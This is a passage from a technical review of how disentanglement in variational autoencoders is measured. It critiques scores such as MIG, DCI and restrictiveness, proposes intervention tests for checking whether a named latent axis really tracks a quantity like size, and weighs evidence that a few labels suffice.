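At that ratio, with 10 axes and 20 samples, Joshi and colleagues give 0.48 as the value of this formula. They attribute the difference from 0.83 to small-sample effects. But the strongest of ten chance correlations among 20 samples averages only about 0.42, so the procedure they describe should give a score lower than 0.83. Even a score of 0.4 would be misleading for noise.

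The inflation comes from searching for the best axis. People who anchor an axis before training can avoid it by testing only that axis. With 100 labelled images, the absolute correlation expected by chance is then about 0.08. Searching 32 axes after training for one to call "size" raises it to about 0.26, by the formula above. Joshi and colleagues recommend calculating every score for a random code of the same dimensions and reporting the result next to the real score.

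Their study leaves out discrete factors and stochastic encoders. VAEs have stochastic encoders, so the results apply most directly to scores calculated from the encoder's means. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with a VAE's noisy samples.

### Quantities tied by a law

Joshi and colleagues illustrate another difficulty with a circuit that contains a resistor. Its four measurable quantities are temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$, and two laws connect them:

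$$R = R_0\big(1+\alpha(T-T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR$$

$R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ is a property of the material. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely.

Suppose an encoder has one perfectly accurate axis for each quantity. The resistance axis predicts temperature as precisely as the temperature axis does, so temperature has a MIG and a SAP of zero. DCI disentanglement can also drop, because a probe can use either axis to predict temperature and may split the importance between them. Joshi and colleagues observed this drop in a constructed code where one factor was a function of another, particularly when there were few factors.

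An encoder with axes for only temperature and current also loses no information, since these determine resistance and voltage. A probe can recover resistance from temperature. In the experiments, however, the probes failed to recover a factor that depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, and the scores penalised the code as if it had lost that factor. MCC did not penalise any omission, because it counts only the pairs it can form. It gave a perfect score to a code that kept only one of ten independent factors.

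A low score for the temperature axis may therefore reflect the physics of the circuit rather than an error in the encoder. Joshi and colleagues add that we cannot tell from the code alone which of the quantities a model should represent, because that depends on how people want to use the model.

### A perfect gap for a faulty axis

The twisted code shows the limits of comparing one axis with one factor. It copies size to axis 1 but rotates the shape's position on axes 2 and 3 by an angle that depends on size. Axis 1 shares information with size and no other factor, and neither of the other axes shares any with size. Size therefore gets perfect MIG and SAP scores, yet changing axis 1 also moves the drawn shape horizontally and vertically.

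| Twist per unit of size | MIG and SAP for size | MCC, all factors | R², linear probe, all factors | R², flexible probe, all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 degrees | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 90 degrees | 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1 |

These values assume unlimited data and exact estimates. A twist of 10 degrees hardly changes any score. A strong twist lowers some averages, but only through the entries for the two positions. A fixed rotation of axes 2 and 3 would also lower the MCC, for reasons unrelated to axis 1.

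DCI can detect the twist if its probe is flexible enough. The horizontal position equals

$$z_2\cos(kz_1) + z_3\sin(kz_1)$$

where $k$ is the twist per unit of size. A probe built from decision trees needs axis 1 to calculate this, so axis 1 gains importance for position and its disentanglement falls below 1. A linear probe gives axis 1 no importance for position and a perfect disentanglement score, because the two are uncorrelated. Two teams could therefore score the same axis with "DCI" and reach different conclusions. Even with the flexible probe, a lower score would not show whether the cause was a twist or ordinary leakage, and only changing axis 1 and decoding the result tests its effect directly.

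### Directions, dimensions and noisy labels

Some models separate the factors along directions that combine several latent axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, look for these directions before calculating MIG. They hold one factor fixed, encode images in which the other factors vary, and find the direction along which the codes vary least. They repeat this for other values of the fixed factor and combine the results.

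For one VAE variant trained on Shapes3D, the average MIG was 0.08 along the axes and 0.67 along the estimated directions. For an ordinary VAE, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. The variant had largely separated the factors, but naming its raw axes would still have been wrong. People could name the estimated directions instead, but finding them requires images with known factors.

Ziogas and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement increases with the number of dimensions, even for random codes. On their simulated vowels, a large trained speech model's score fell from 0.89 with its original 768 dimensions to 0.38 after they used PCA to reduce these to 192. PCA also rotates the axes and discards some information, which may explain part of the fall.

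They then tested how far a ranking of seven models depended on the test data. They changed 10% or 30% of the labels, made some factor values rarer, correlated the factors, merged speakers into groups, or added axes of pure noise. The rankings, based on four scores, stayed fairly similar to the original, with a Kendall's tau between 0.60 and 0.95 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). The choice of scores affected one of their own models more than these changes did. It came first in eight of the ten altered tests but sixth when they averaged all their scores. A stable ranking of whole models doesn't show that any particular axis encodes the quantity it is named after.

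### Scores that need no true factors

Most real datasets have no list of true factors, so some scores use only the model and its data. One such score measures how strongly the axes depend on one another. In Ziogas and colleagues' tests on real speech, PCA's axes were almost uncorrelated, but its DCI disentanglement was only 0.23.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, examine which features of the data are associated with which axis. One of their tools varies each axis in turn, decodes the results and records how much every output feature changes, and another relates features to axes by regression. Because the order of the axes can differ between training runs, they train several models and match up the axes before combining the results. Their latent space separation index summarises how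 separate the axes' patterns are in one number.

Lang and colleagues report that the index agrees well with scores that use the true factors, and they describe it as a non-causal substitute when those factors are unavailable. The index can indicate that different axes correspond to different features. But the calculation uses no size labels, so even a perfect score could not confirm that the axis called "size" varies with size.

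## Testing one named axis by changing it

Disentanglement scores compare an encoder's latent values with the true factors on a fixed set of images. Learning what an axis responds to and how it affects the decoder's output requires changing one thing and recording what else changes. The procedure below does this for a size axis.

| Step | What to do | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On labelled images kept out of training, plot the axis reading against the true size | the axis does not measure size, or its scale is distorted |
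| 2 | Change only the size in the input and record every axis | if the size axis stays still, it was following something else; if other axes move, their readings depend on size |
| 3 | Change everything except size and record the size axis | the size axis also carries something else |
| 4 | Change only the size axis, decode, and measure the output with a separate instrument | the axis does not control size, or also changes something else |
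| 5 | Try to predict size from the leftover axes and from the encoder's variances | size information is stored outside the named axis's mean |
| 6 | Repeat with new random seeds, and on images without the usual correlations | the name is right only for one training run or one dataset |

### What the encoder responds to

If the readings in the first plot do not rise or fall steadily with size, the axis cannot be used even to rank the shapes by size. If they are in order but bunched towards the middle, as the KL penalty tends to make them, a curve fitted to half of the labelled images can convert the readings to sizes, and the other half can be used to measure the remaining error. Where the curve is flat, different sizes give the same reading, so no fitted curve can separate them. The plot also doesn't cover sizes outside the range of the labels. Scatter around the curve may be noise, but if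 the red shapes lie above it and the blue ones below, the axis also responds to colour.

An axis named "size" that actually follows redness can still produce a good plot against size if large shapes are usually red. Redrawing the same red circle at a larger size exposes this, because the reading will not change. This is easy when software draws the images. Otherwise, testers need pairs of images that differ only in size for step 2, and pairs that share only their size for step 3. Shu and colleagues point out that such pairs are enough to test the encoder without knowing the actual sizes.

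When a leftover axis moves as size changes, the pattern of movement helps to identify the cause. If the axis simply copies size, it moves in the same direction for every shape that grows. In the twisted code, where size rotates the position readings, the direction depends on where the shape is, and the movements average to zero over many shapes. The test should therefore average the squared movements.

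### Scoring consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues turn these two tests into scores. Let $s$ be the size of a shape and $t$ its other factors. Let $e_1$ be the reading on the size axis and $e_{\text{rest}}$ the readings on all the other axes. A prime marks a value drawn again, taking into account whatever is held fixed. The normalised consistency score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(e_1(s,t) - e_1(s,t')\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(e_1(s,t) - e_1(s',t')\big)^2}$$

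and its restrictiveness counterpart is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e_{\text{rest}}(s,t) - e_{\text{rest}}(s',t)\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e_{\text{rest}}(s,t) - e_{\text{rest}}(s',t')\big\|^2}$$

Each numerator measures how much the readings move when they should not, and each denominator measures how much the same readings move when every factor changes. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The consistency score is the share of the reading's variance that size can explain, whether or not the relationship is linear. If size and redness are independent and have equal variance, an axis that returns 0.8 × size + 0.6 × redness scores 0.64 for consistency. An idle axis has no score, because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

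The twisted code copies size to axis 1 and rotates the position by $k$ radians per unit of size. Redrawing the position never changes the value on axis 1, so $C = 1$.

For restrictiveness, take a shape at position $p$ and change its size from $s$ to $s'$. Axes 2 and 3 contain the same position rotated by two different angles, so the squared distance between the readings is

$$2\|p\|^2\big(1 - \cos k(s-s')\big)$$

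The two coordinates of $p$ are standard Gaussians, so $\|p\|^2$ averages 2. The difference $s - s'$ is a Gaussian with variance 2, which makes the average cosine $e^{-k^2}$. The numerator is therefore $4(1-e^{-k^2})$. When every factor changes, the position readings are two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and their average squared distance is 4. This gives

$$R = 1 - \frac{4(1-e^{-k^2})}{4} = e^{-k^2}$$

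| Twist per unit of size | Consistency | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 degrees | 1 | 0.97 |
| 45 degrees | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90 degrees | 1 | 0.085 |

The decoder versions of the scores have the same values in this example. Restrictiveness detects a strong twist for which size had a perfect mutual information gap. However, a score of 0.97 makes the axis look better than it is, because even a small twist adds up over the full range of sizes.

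Pooling the other axes can hide even a strong twist. If the images had eight more independent factors, each encoded perfectly by its own axis, the restrictiveness score for a twist of 90 degrees per unit would rise from 0.085 to 0.82. Calculating the score separately for each of the other factors avoids this.

### Rare but large errors

An average can also hide a large but rare error. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues propose an interventional robustness score based on the worst case in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018). For each size, they compare the average reading at that size with the reading under every setting of the other factors, and keep the largest difference. They average these maximum differences over the sizes, divide by the largest deviation that occurs when nothing is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

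Suppose sizes are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the axis value equals the size except in one orientation, which occurs in 1% of images and makes the value 2 units too high. The consistency score is 0.97, but the robustness score is only 0.50.

Suter and colleagues found a similar axis when they scored 50 axes, ten from each of five models trained on dSprites. It was in the top 33% by mutual information and the top 18% by importance for predicting a single factor, but in the bottom 4% for robustness. On average its value followed the size of the shape almost linearly, but changing the shape's position or orientation could shift it considerably. The axis still ranked high on the other two scores because they measure one factor at a time, and the effects of position and orientation were each noisy on their own.

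A worst-case score has the opposite weakness, since a single faulty image can determine it. Suter and colleagues recommend using both kinds of score. Their standard version also assigns each axis to whichever factor gives it the highest score, so an axis named "size" could score well by reliably tracking position. People testing a name should choose the factor in advance. The twisted size axis scores a perfect 1 here too, because the score tests only whether the named axis's value stays the same.

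### Measuring what the decoder draws

To test the decoder, testers set the size axis to several values, keep the other axes fixed, and measure everything they can in the output. They then fix the size axis and resample the others to check whether the output size stays the same. If the output size barely changes when the size axis moves, the decoder is probably taking the size from somewhere else.

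The model's own encoder is a poor way to measure what changed in the decoded image. If raising the size value makes the decoder draw a redder shape, and the encoder assigns higher size values to redder shapes, encoding the output would falsely indicate that the shape had grown. For drawn shapes, counting the coloured pixels is enough. For handwritten digits and photographs, Bach and colleagues used classifiers trained only on real images, which correctly classified 99.4% of real test digits and 94.1% of real test photographs. Decoded images are often blurrier than real ones, so the measurement method is worth checking on reconstructions of images in which the object's size is known.

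Pati and Lerch could calculate a melody's attributes directly from its notes. For 1,024 test melodies, they set each named axis to six values between the lowest and highest that the encoder had returned for a validation set, then counted how often each of the nine attributes changed. The models trained with a classifier or with cross-entropy changed fewer unintended attributes than the model trained with the ordering loss, although all three had similar disentanglement scores. Musical scale often changed when they moved axes named after something else.

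Their count includes every change, even one in the wrong direction. They also rescaled the results so that the largest count for each axis was 1, which hides axes that have little effect. Plotting the measured attribute against the axis value would show both problems.

Good reconstructions cannot replace this test. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, studies systems that categorize each latent code twice, once by the inputs the encoder maps to it and once by the output the decoder produces from it. The paper constructs two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly, have the same loss on every example and generate the same distribution of data. The two categories always agree in one VAE and never agree in the other.

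The construction divides a square latent space into a grid whose rows are the encoder's categories and whose columns are the decoder's. One model places its data in the diagonal cells, where the categories match, and the other places its data in the same number of off-diagonal cells, where they differ. Even the mutual information between the two categories is the same in both models, because each encoder category still pairs with exactly one decoder category. Testers therefore need a table that keeps the category names and shows, for example, how often a code in the encoder's "large" region decodes to a small shape.

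Hayashi found that in VAEs trained on handwritten digits, the categories agreed for 77% of codes from encoded images but only 53% of codes drawn from the prior. A test that starts only from encoded images may therefore give overly optimistic results for people who generate new images from random codes.

### Pictures of a sliding axis

Most papers show the decoder's behaviour with a traversal, a row of images decoded while one axis varies and the others stay fixed. A traversal shows exactly what the decoder outputs along one line through the latent space. It can prove that varying an axis sometimes changes the size of the object in the image, and it can reveal a fault, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the space.

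If an axis misbehaves for 10% of starting codes, a test with two random starting images will miss the problem 81% of the time, and a test with 30 will miss it 4% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues used two starting images and concluded that the pictures clearly demonstrate one kind of concept per axis, although their plots showed size information on a leftover axis.

Showing only selected examples weakens the evidence further. Ganguli and colleagues began from one sample image and, for lack of space, showed only the six most sensitive of ten axes. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) shows some of the "more meaningful traversals" its authors could find. These choices are reasonable for illustrating a model, but they prevent readers from estimating how often an axis fails.

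Shu and colleagues illustrated each factor with three rows of twelve images, using new random values on the other axes for each row. Such a grid can reveal failures of both restrictiveness and consistency, but people have to notice small changes in position or shade by eye.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tested how much people learn from different ways of exploring a model. In its main task, participants adjusted the latent values until the output matched a target. Their success and difficulty ratings differed clearly between a model with mixed axes and one whose axes were the true factors. According to the study, this task gave people meaningfully different levels of understanding of the models, while a task about single dimensions did not.

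A slide can also leave the region that the data occupy. Many papers slide every axis from −3 to 3, which suits an axis whose values have a standard deviation of 1. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* found axes with a much smaller spread. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a value of 3 is ten standard deviations out, and the decoder received nothing like it in training. The paper instead set the range from 1.5 times the lowest value to 1.5 times the highest among 128 images, which still goes beyond the data at both ends.

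Changing one axis can produce an unfamiliar combination of values even when each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose the size and redness axes each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A small blue shape at (−1.5, −1.5) is about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, by a measure that accounts for the correlation. Changing only the size value to 1.5 puts the code 6.7 standard deviations away. A strange image there does not show that the axis is misnamed, and a good one shows only that the decoder extrapolated well in this case. Testers can measure this distance for every decoded code and report results for familiar and unfamiliar codes separately.

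### Counting changed pixels

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) measure the effects of interventions instead of judging them by eye. They change factors in the input, change single latent axes, copy the activity of individual neurons from one image's run into another's, and estimate how much of an effect passes through each layer. They trained six types of model on five datasets with three random seeds each, 90 runs in total, always with ten latent axes.

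Their measure of an axis's effect, causal effect strength, is the average squared change in the decoded pixels when the axis moves within [−3, 3]. They report a trade-off in which models with better DCI disentanglement have weaker effects per axis. The correlations below use the averages for each model type and exclude one type with discrete codes.

| Dataset | Ordinary VAE, effect and DCI | Beta-VAE, effect and DCI | Correlation of effect and DCI |
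|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.2 and 0.10 | 5.0 and 0.31 | −0.95 |
| Shapes3D | 22.8 and 0.67 | 18.8 and 0.81 | −0.98 |
| CelebA (faces) | 15.9 and 0.10 | 14.9 and 0.09 | 0.18 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 3.4 and 0.27 | 2.4 and 0.22 | 0.49 |

The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The correlation for dSprites is calculated from only five averages, and it weakens from −0.95 to −0.42 without the beta-VAE. For Shapes3D, the published averages give −0.92 with all five model types, and −0.98 only if one is left out. On the fifth dataset, DCI produced infinite values for several models. The paper still concludes that the trade-off holds on all five datasets. In its summary, it also names FactorVAE as the best model on the fifth dataset, with a mutual information gap of 0.079, but in its detailed results three other models have higher gaps, up to 0.105.

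For testing a name, the larger problem is that effect strength measures how much the pixels change, regardless of what they depict. An axis named "size" that only changed the colour of a wall would have a strong effect. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and slightly recolouring the whole image can give similar values. Their measure can identify an axis that the decoder ignores, but it cannot confirm that an axis named "size" controls size. It also fails for models with discrete codes, because they replace a changed value with the nearest allowed one. The framework comes closest to testing the name when it changes one factor in the input and records which axes respond.

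### Hidden copies and new training runs

To check whether the remaining axes also encode size, testers train a flexible probe to predict size from those axes' means and variances, then test it on new images. They can also try to predict colour from the variance on the size axis. If size and colour are correlated in the data, testers should subtract how well the true value of one predicts the other.

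If a probe can recover the named quantity from the other dimensions, the model fails an auditor's test. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a different probe might still find the information. Someone who edits images also needs to know whether the decoder uses the copy in the other dimensions. Bach and colleagues tested this by swapping codes between images, and Fraser and Wielopolski by deleting an anchored axis.

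A test on one trained model is weak evidence about the next one. In Roy and colleagues' three runs of the beta-VAE on dSprites, DCI ranged from 0.16 to 0.47. Three runs are too few to estimate the average precisely, since its conventional 95% confidence interval is about −0.09 to 0.70. Similarly, if an axis passes a test in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten passes out of ten lower that limit to 26%.

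The images also need to include different combinations of colour and size, because only small red shapes and large blue ones will reveal an axis that estimates size from colour.

### When size cannot change alone

The direct test of the encoder changes one quantity in the input and keeps the others fixed. This is impossible with real galaxies or patients, because nobody can change only a galaxy's size or a patient's age. The calibration plot, the probes and the repeated training runs are still possible because they need only labelled data. It is also still possible to change the value along the named axis and decode the result.

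Statistical adjustment can sometimes replace direct intervention. Suppose half the shapes are large, and 90% of the large shapes but only 10% of the small ones are red, with the rest blue. A perfect size axis that is 1 for large shapes and 0 for small ones averages 0.9 on red shapes and 0.1 on blue ones, as if it responded strongly to colour. Suter and colleagues correct for this by weighting the sizes within each colour by their shares of the whole dataset. Both averages then become 0.5, so the apparent effect of colour disappears.

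The correction needs every relevant combination to occur in the data, because it can't give more weight to small red shapes if there are none. It also requires labels for all the other factors that matter, and it assumes that the factors do not cause one another. Temperature and resistance in a circuit violate that assumption, because heating a resistor changes its resistance.

Some quantities cannot vary alone. For example, a body's volume cannot change while its shape and maximum diameter stay fixed. Testers then have to say which other quantities may change. When a combination is possible but missing from the data, a simulator can supply it, but the result applies to real images only if the encoder treats simulated images the same way.

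If every large shape in the data is red and every small one is blue, researchers can still claim that the axis predicts size on similar images, with a stated error, but not that it measures size rather than redness. If moving the axis makes the decoded shape both larger and redder, they can claim that it controls size and redness together.

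## How strong the evidence is that a few labels suffice

Most of the evidence that a few labels are enough comes from one large experiment. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models and concluded that 100 or 1,000 labelled images can reliably produce disentangled codes, even when the labels are imprecise. But in their main experiments every factor had a label, while people who name an axis often have labels for only one or two quantities. Studies of scientific and medical data are closer to that situation, although most of them use far more labels.

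### Two uses for 100 labelled images

The images come from four standard datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (computer-drawn cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. Each labelled image comes with a value for every factor, so 100 labelled images from Shapes3D, which has six factors, provide 600 values.

Locatello and colleagues compared two ways of using a few labelled images. In *selection*, they trained 36 models without labels, used the labelled images to calculate a disentanglement score for each, and kept the best. In *training on labels*, they computed the label loss on 90% of the labelled images and used the other 10% to choose among 36 models. With 100 labelled images, they therefore had ten for choosing the model. They did this for four types of VAE and five draws of labelled images.

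Each trial compared four chosen models trained with labels against four trained without them, on one dataset and one of six disentanglement scores. If training with labels made no difference, a label-trained model would have the best score about half the time. With 100 labelled images, a label-trained model had the best score in 70.5% of trials.

That figure measures how often training on labels won, not by how much. It also depends on how well the competing models were selected. Training on labels won 54% to 65% of the comparisons, depending on the type of VAE, when the competing models were selected by the mutual information gap (MIG), and 72% to 82% when they were selected by the SAP score. Computing SAP requires training a classifier for each factor, which is difficult with so few images. One factor in Cars3D has 183 possible values, more than the number of labelled images. With 1,000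 labelled images, training on labels won about 75% of comparisons even against models selected by MIG.

The smaller leads may be due to chance. Locatello and colleagues give these percentages a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points, using a formula that treats 120 comparisons as independent. The 120 comparisons consist of five draws of labels, four collections and six scores, so they involve only 20 pairs of models, each scored six times. If the six scores always agreed, the standard deviation of a 54% win rate would be

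$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 points. With 100 labelled images, careful selection may therefore be about as good as training on labels for some types of VAE.

The unlabelled images clearly helped. On SmallNORB, an encoder trained only on the labelled images, with no decoder or KL penalty, had lower DCI disentanglement than models that also learned from unlabelled images. Giving the label loss more weight also brought the code closer to one axis per factor, whereas stronger penalties had not reliably done so in the group's earlier study without labels.

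### Rough, noisy and missing labels

People who label images in a hurry make mistakes and use broad categories. To imitate this, Locatello and colleagues reduced every factor to at most five values, or gave each value a 10% chance of being random. In another version, they labelled only two randomly chosen factors. They also shuffled the order of each factor's values, so that sizes might run small, large, medium.

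The table gives the share of comparisons in which training on labels did better. The ranges cover the four types of VAE. In the last row, the competing models were selected using labels in the correct order.

| Labels | Overall, 100 images | Against selection by MIG, 100 images | Against selection by MIG, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% | 54–65% | 74–75% |
| At most five values | 64.8% | 50–61% | 63–75% |
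| 10% chance of a random value | 67.5% | 50–63% | 64–73% |
| Only two factors | 50.0% | 34–48% | 47–69% |
| Shuffled order | – | 31–40% | 42–48% |

With 1,000 labelled images, models trained on labels that used broad categories or contained occasional errors scored close to models trained on exact labels. Broad categories sometimes gave better results than exact labels, perhaps because they reduced overfitting. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors roughly instead of fewer factors precisely.

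The row for two labelled factors is the most relevant to a named axis and the least encouraging. Overall, the two approaches tied with 100 labelled images, and training on labels did better 62.6% of the time with 1,000. Training on labels did worse than selection by MIG more often than it did better with 100 images, for every type of VAE.

The final scores average over all the factors, so this result does not show that the labels failed to separate the two labelled factors. Suppose a model trained on labels for two of the five factors in dSprites has a gap of 0.9 for each of those two and 0.1 for each of the other three. Its average is 0.42, the same as that of a model with a gap of 0.42 for every factor, but it is much more useful to someone who needs only the two labelled factors. It is equally possible that the labelled factors scored low and the others scored high.

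Shuffling the order of the label values removed the advantage of training on them. An encoder could still reach the lowest possible label loss, and the disentanglement scores ignore order, so the drop reflects poorer separation of the factors. Much of the benefit seems to come from labels whose order matches gradual changes in the images, as it does for size and position. Object types have no such order and are numbered arbitrarily, so their labels may be better used to select a model than to train one.

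### How far the result extends

The models had ten latent axes and dSprites has five factors, so five axes were left over. Since every factor already had its own axis, the leftover axes had nothing to encode, and the best Shapes3D model did not use its extra axes. With photographs, the leftover axes have to encode the background, the lighting and everything else without a label, and they may also encode a copy of the size. Locatello and colleagues call separating only some factors an interesting extension of their work. They say it is unclear how to adapt existing scores to this case, because those scores measure the separation of all factors.

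Their scores also do not measure whether size ended up on its assigned axis. The label loss on the held-out images does measure this, but the study uses it only to choose between models.

"Reliably" here describes the best of 36 models. The results do not show how likely a single training run is to succeed, which matters to someone who can train only one model. The whole experiment took about 8.6 years of computing on one graphics processor, or roughly an hour and a half per model, so a set of 36 took about two days. Training 36 models is practical for images of 64 by 64 pixels, but not when each model takes weeks to train.

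The factors in these collections are also independent of one another. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images with correlated factors, but only to correct the axes after training. Their partial success therefore does not show how well a label loss would work when factors are correlated.

Finally, the only evidence about the decoder is the published pictures of traversals from the best Shapes3D models with 1,000 labelled images. The pictures look convincing, but nobody measured what changed in them.

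### Five labelled simulations

Even fewer labels worked on simulated physics. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, simulated liquid flowing through porous ground from one well to another. Two random parameters determined how easily the liquid passed through each point. The VAE received the resulting pressure and velocity on a grid of 65 by 65 points, and had two latent axes, one for each parameter.

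Without labels, the outcome depended heavily on the random start. Of two runs with identical settings, one separated the parameters nearly perfectly and the other did not. A user could not have identified the better model from the losses, which were almost the same (−9.50 and −9.42).

Jacobsen and Duraisamy then added a label loss for a few simulations, equal to the negative log of the density that the encoder's Gaussian assigns to the true parameter $\theta$. Up to a constant, the loss for one axis is

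$$-\log q(\theta|x) = \frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

Unlike the cross-entropy loss, this loss also trains the variance. If the mean differs from the label by 0.2, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is 0.2, so an encoder that is often wrong learns to output a larger $\sigma$.

With the fewest labels, results varied widely between runs. They became consistently good with five labelled simulations, about 1% as many as the 512 unlabelled ones. With 15 to 41 labelled simulations (3% to 8%), repeated runs produced nearly identical codes even though each used a different set of labelled examples.

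The ordinary training losses did not change with the number of labels. This suggests that the labels mainly determined which of several solutions with the same VAE loss the training reached. If those solutions differ only by a rotation, a model with two latent dimensions has only one angle to determine, and a few labels can determine it. A rotation in ten dimensions has 45 angles, and real codes can also differ in more complicated ways, so five labels may not be enough for a larger model. Jacobsen and Duraisamy tested labels only with two parameters. In their 20 runs with three parameters and no labels, the model never separated the parameters, even though it could learn its own prior.

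Jacobsen and Duraisamy's score divides each axis's largest covariance with a parameter by the sum of its covariances with all the parameters, then averages the results over the axes. With two parameters, the score runs from 0.5 to 1. An axis with a correlation of 0.8 with one parameter and 0.6 with the other scores only 0.57, so the score detects such mixtures well. It is less suitable for models with leftover axes, as they acknowledge, because an idle axis distorts the average and a duplicate axis can score perfectly. Their experiment has no leftover axes, which avoids this problem but also means that it provides no evidence about duplicates. They also did not test the decoder by moving one axis at a time.

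Correlated parameters remained a problem. Jacobsen and Duraisamy never observed complete disentanglement in that case and left it for future work.

### Simulated galaxies and tables

Two later methods for scientific data need much more information than this. In the Aux-VAE experiments, Ganguli and colleagues used simulated galaxy images, each determined by five quantities: the galaxy's radius, its brightness, two numbers that describe how gravity has distorted its shape, and the amount of blur. Every image came with the values of the named quantities, which were either all five, only the radius and the two distortions, or only the brightness and the blur.

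Their main score divides each named quantity's largest correlation with any one axis by the sum of its correlations with all the axes.

| Quantities with labels | Aux-VAE | IDVAE, another model with labels |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Radius and two distortions | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Brightness and blur | 0.81 | 0.59 |

An unlabelled beta-VAE scored 0.48. Aux-VAE does better on this score partly because its training loss penalises the same kind of correlations that the score measures. The rows are also hard to compare because each averages over a different set of quantities. The average is higher when brightness has no label, but Aux-VAE did not necessarily represent the radius better in that case.

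Ganguli and colleagues ran a more informative check using the decoder. They encoded 1,000 test images, added random noise to either the named axes or the leftover axes, and compared the decoded images with the originals. When all five quantities had labels, noise on the leftover axes had no effect on the images, so the decoder was not using any copy of a named quantity on those axes.

When only brightness and blur had labels, noise on the leftover axes severely damaged the images, as expected, because those axes had to encode the radius and the distortions. But the comparison measured overall similarity between images, so it cannot show whether the noise also changed the brightness. The check therefore rules out hidden copies of the labelled quantities only when every quantity has a label, and not in the more realistic case where only some do.

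When Ganguli and colleagues used labels for the radius and distortions, scatterplots suggested that several leftover axes shared the brightness information, but moving these axes did not noticeably change the pictures. Either the decoder barely used them or the change was too subtle to see. Measuring the brightness of the decoded images would have settled this. They also tested the method on dSprites and Cars3D, and plan to validate it on real-world data.

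SE-VAE, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on a known grouping of columns instead of labels. The researchers simulated tables with 4 to 12 independent quantities, each measured by six columns, and added noise and an influence shared by all columns. They also made 15% of the columns respond to a second quantity, so the assumed grouping was slightly wrong. SE-VAE scored above 0.75 on DCI disentanglement with 30,000 to 50,000 rows, well above the six competing methods.

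Those methods were not given the grouping, so the comparison mainly shows how much the grouping helps. The experiment does not show what happens when a researcher puts many columns in the wrong group. The scores also don't directly measure whether the "anxiety" axis, rather than another axis, follows anxiety.

Removing the KL penalty changed each score by at most 0.005 on average. A penalty on dependence between axes raised SAP by 0.24 with 5,000 rows and by 0.08 with 50,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the networks is responsible for the good results. That is plausible, but they inferred it from switching off the penalties rather than from removing the structure.

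### Labels that train the whole code

A label loss does not create a named latent dimension if it lets the model predict the label from the whole code. *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction* (Park, Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with real measurements from TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that records sunlight scattered by the atmosphere over North America. Its VAE makes the data 514 times smaller by reducing 1,028 wavelengths to 32 latent channels and lowering the spatial resolution.

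They trained one version without labels and another that also had to predict four atmospheric quantities from the code. They then trained probes to predict the same quantities from all 32 channels. The table gives each probe's R², including both values where the paper reports two for the same unlabelled model.

| Quantity | Linear probe, no labels | Nonlinear probe, no labels | Nonlinear probe, with labels |
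|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fraction | 0.785 | 0.923 or 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Ozone | 0.545 | 0.754 or 0.811 | 0.815 |
| Formaldehyde | 0.474 | 0.498 or 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.122 | 0.203 or 0.209 | 0.227 |

The labels made almost no difference, except perhaps for ozone, where the size of the gain depends on which of the two unlabelled values is correct. Park and colleagues infer that some quantities are inherently hard to encode. Another possible reason is that the labels are themselves estimates that depend partly on corrections and other data missing from the spectra, so even a perfect encoder could not fully predict them.

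These results also limit how well a single channel could measure a quantity. A linear probe can use any one channel and ignore the rest, so a well-fitted probe on all 32 should do at least as well as the best channel. This means that in the unlabelled model, no channel's correlation with cloud fraction can be much above $\sqrt{0.785}$, or 0.89, and for nitrogen dioxide the limit is about 0.35. The nonlinear probes did better by combining channels or following curved relationships. They kept a similar advantage in the labelled model, so the labels had not moved the information into a simple form. The training did not require a simple form, because it did not tie the labels to particular channels.

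The KL penalty had little influence on the arrangement either. Its weight was one millionth, which makes this model close to an ordinary autoencoder.

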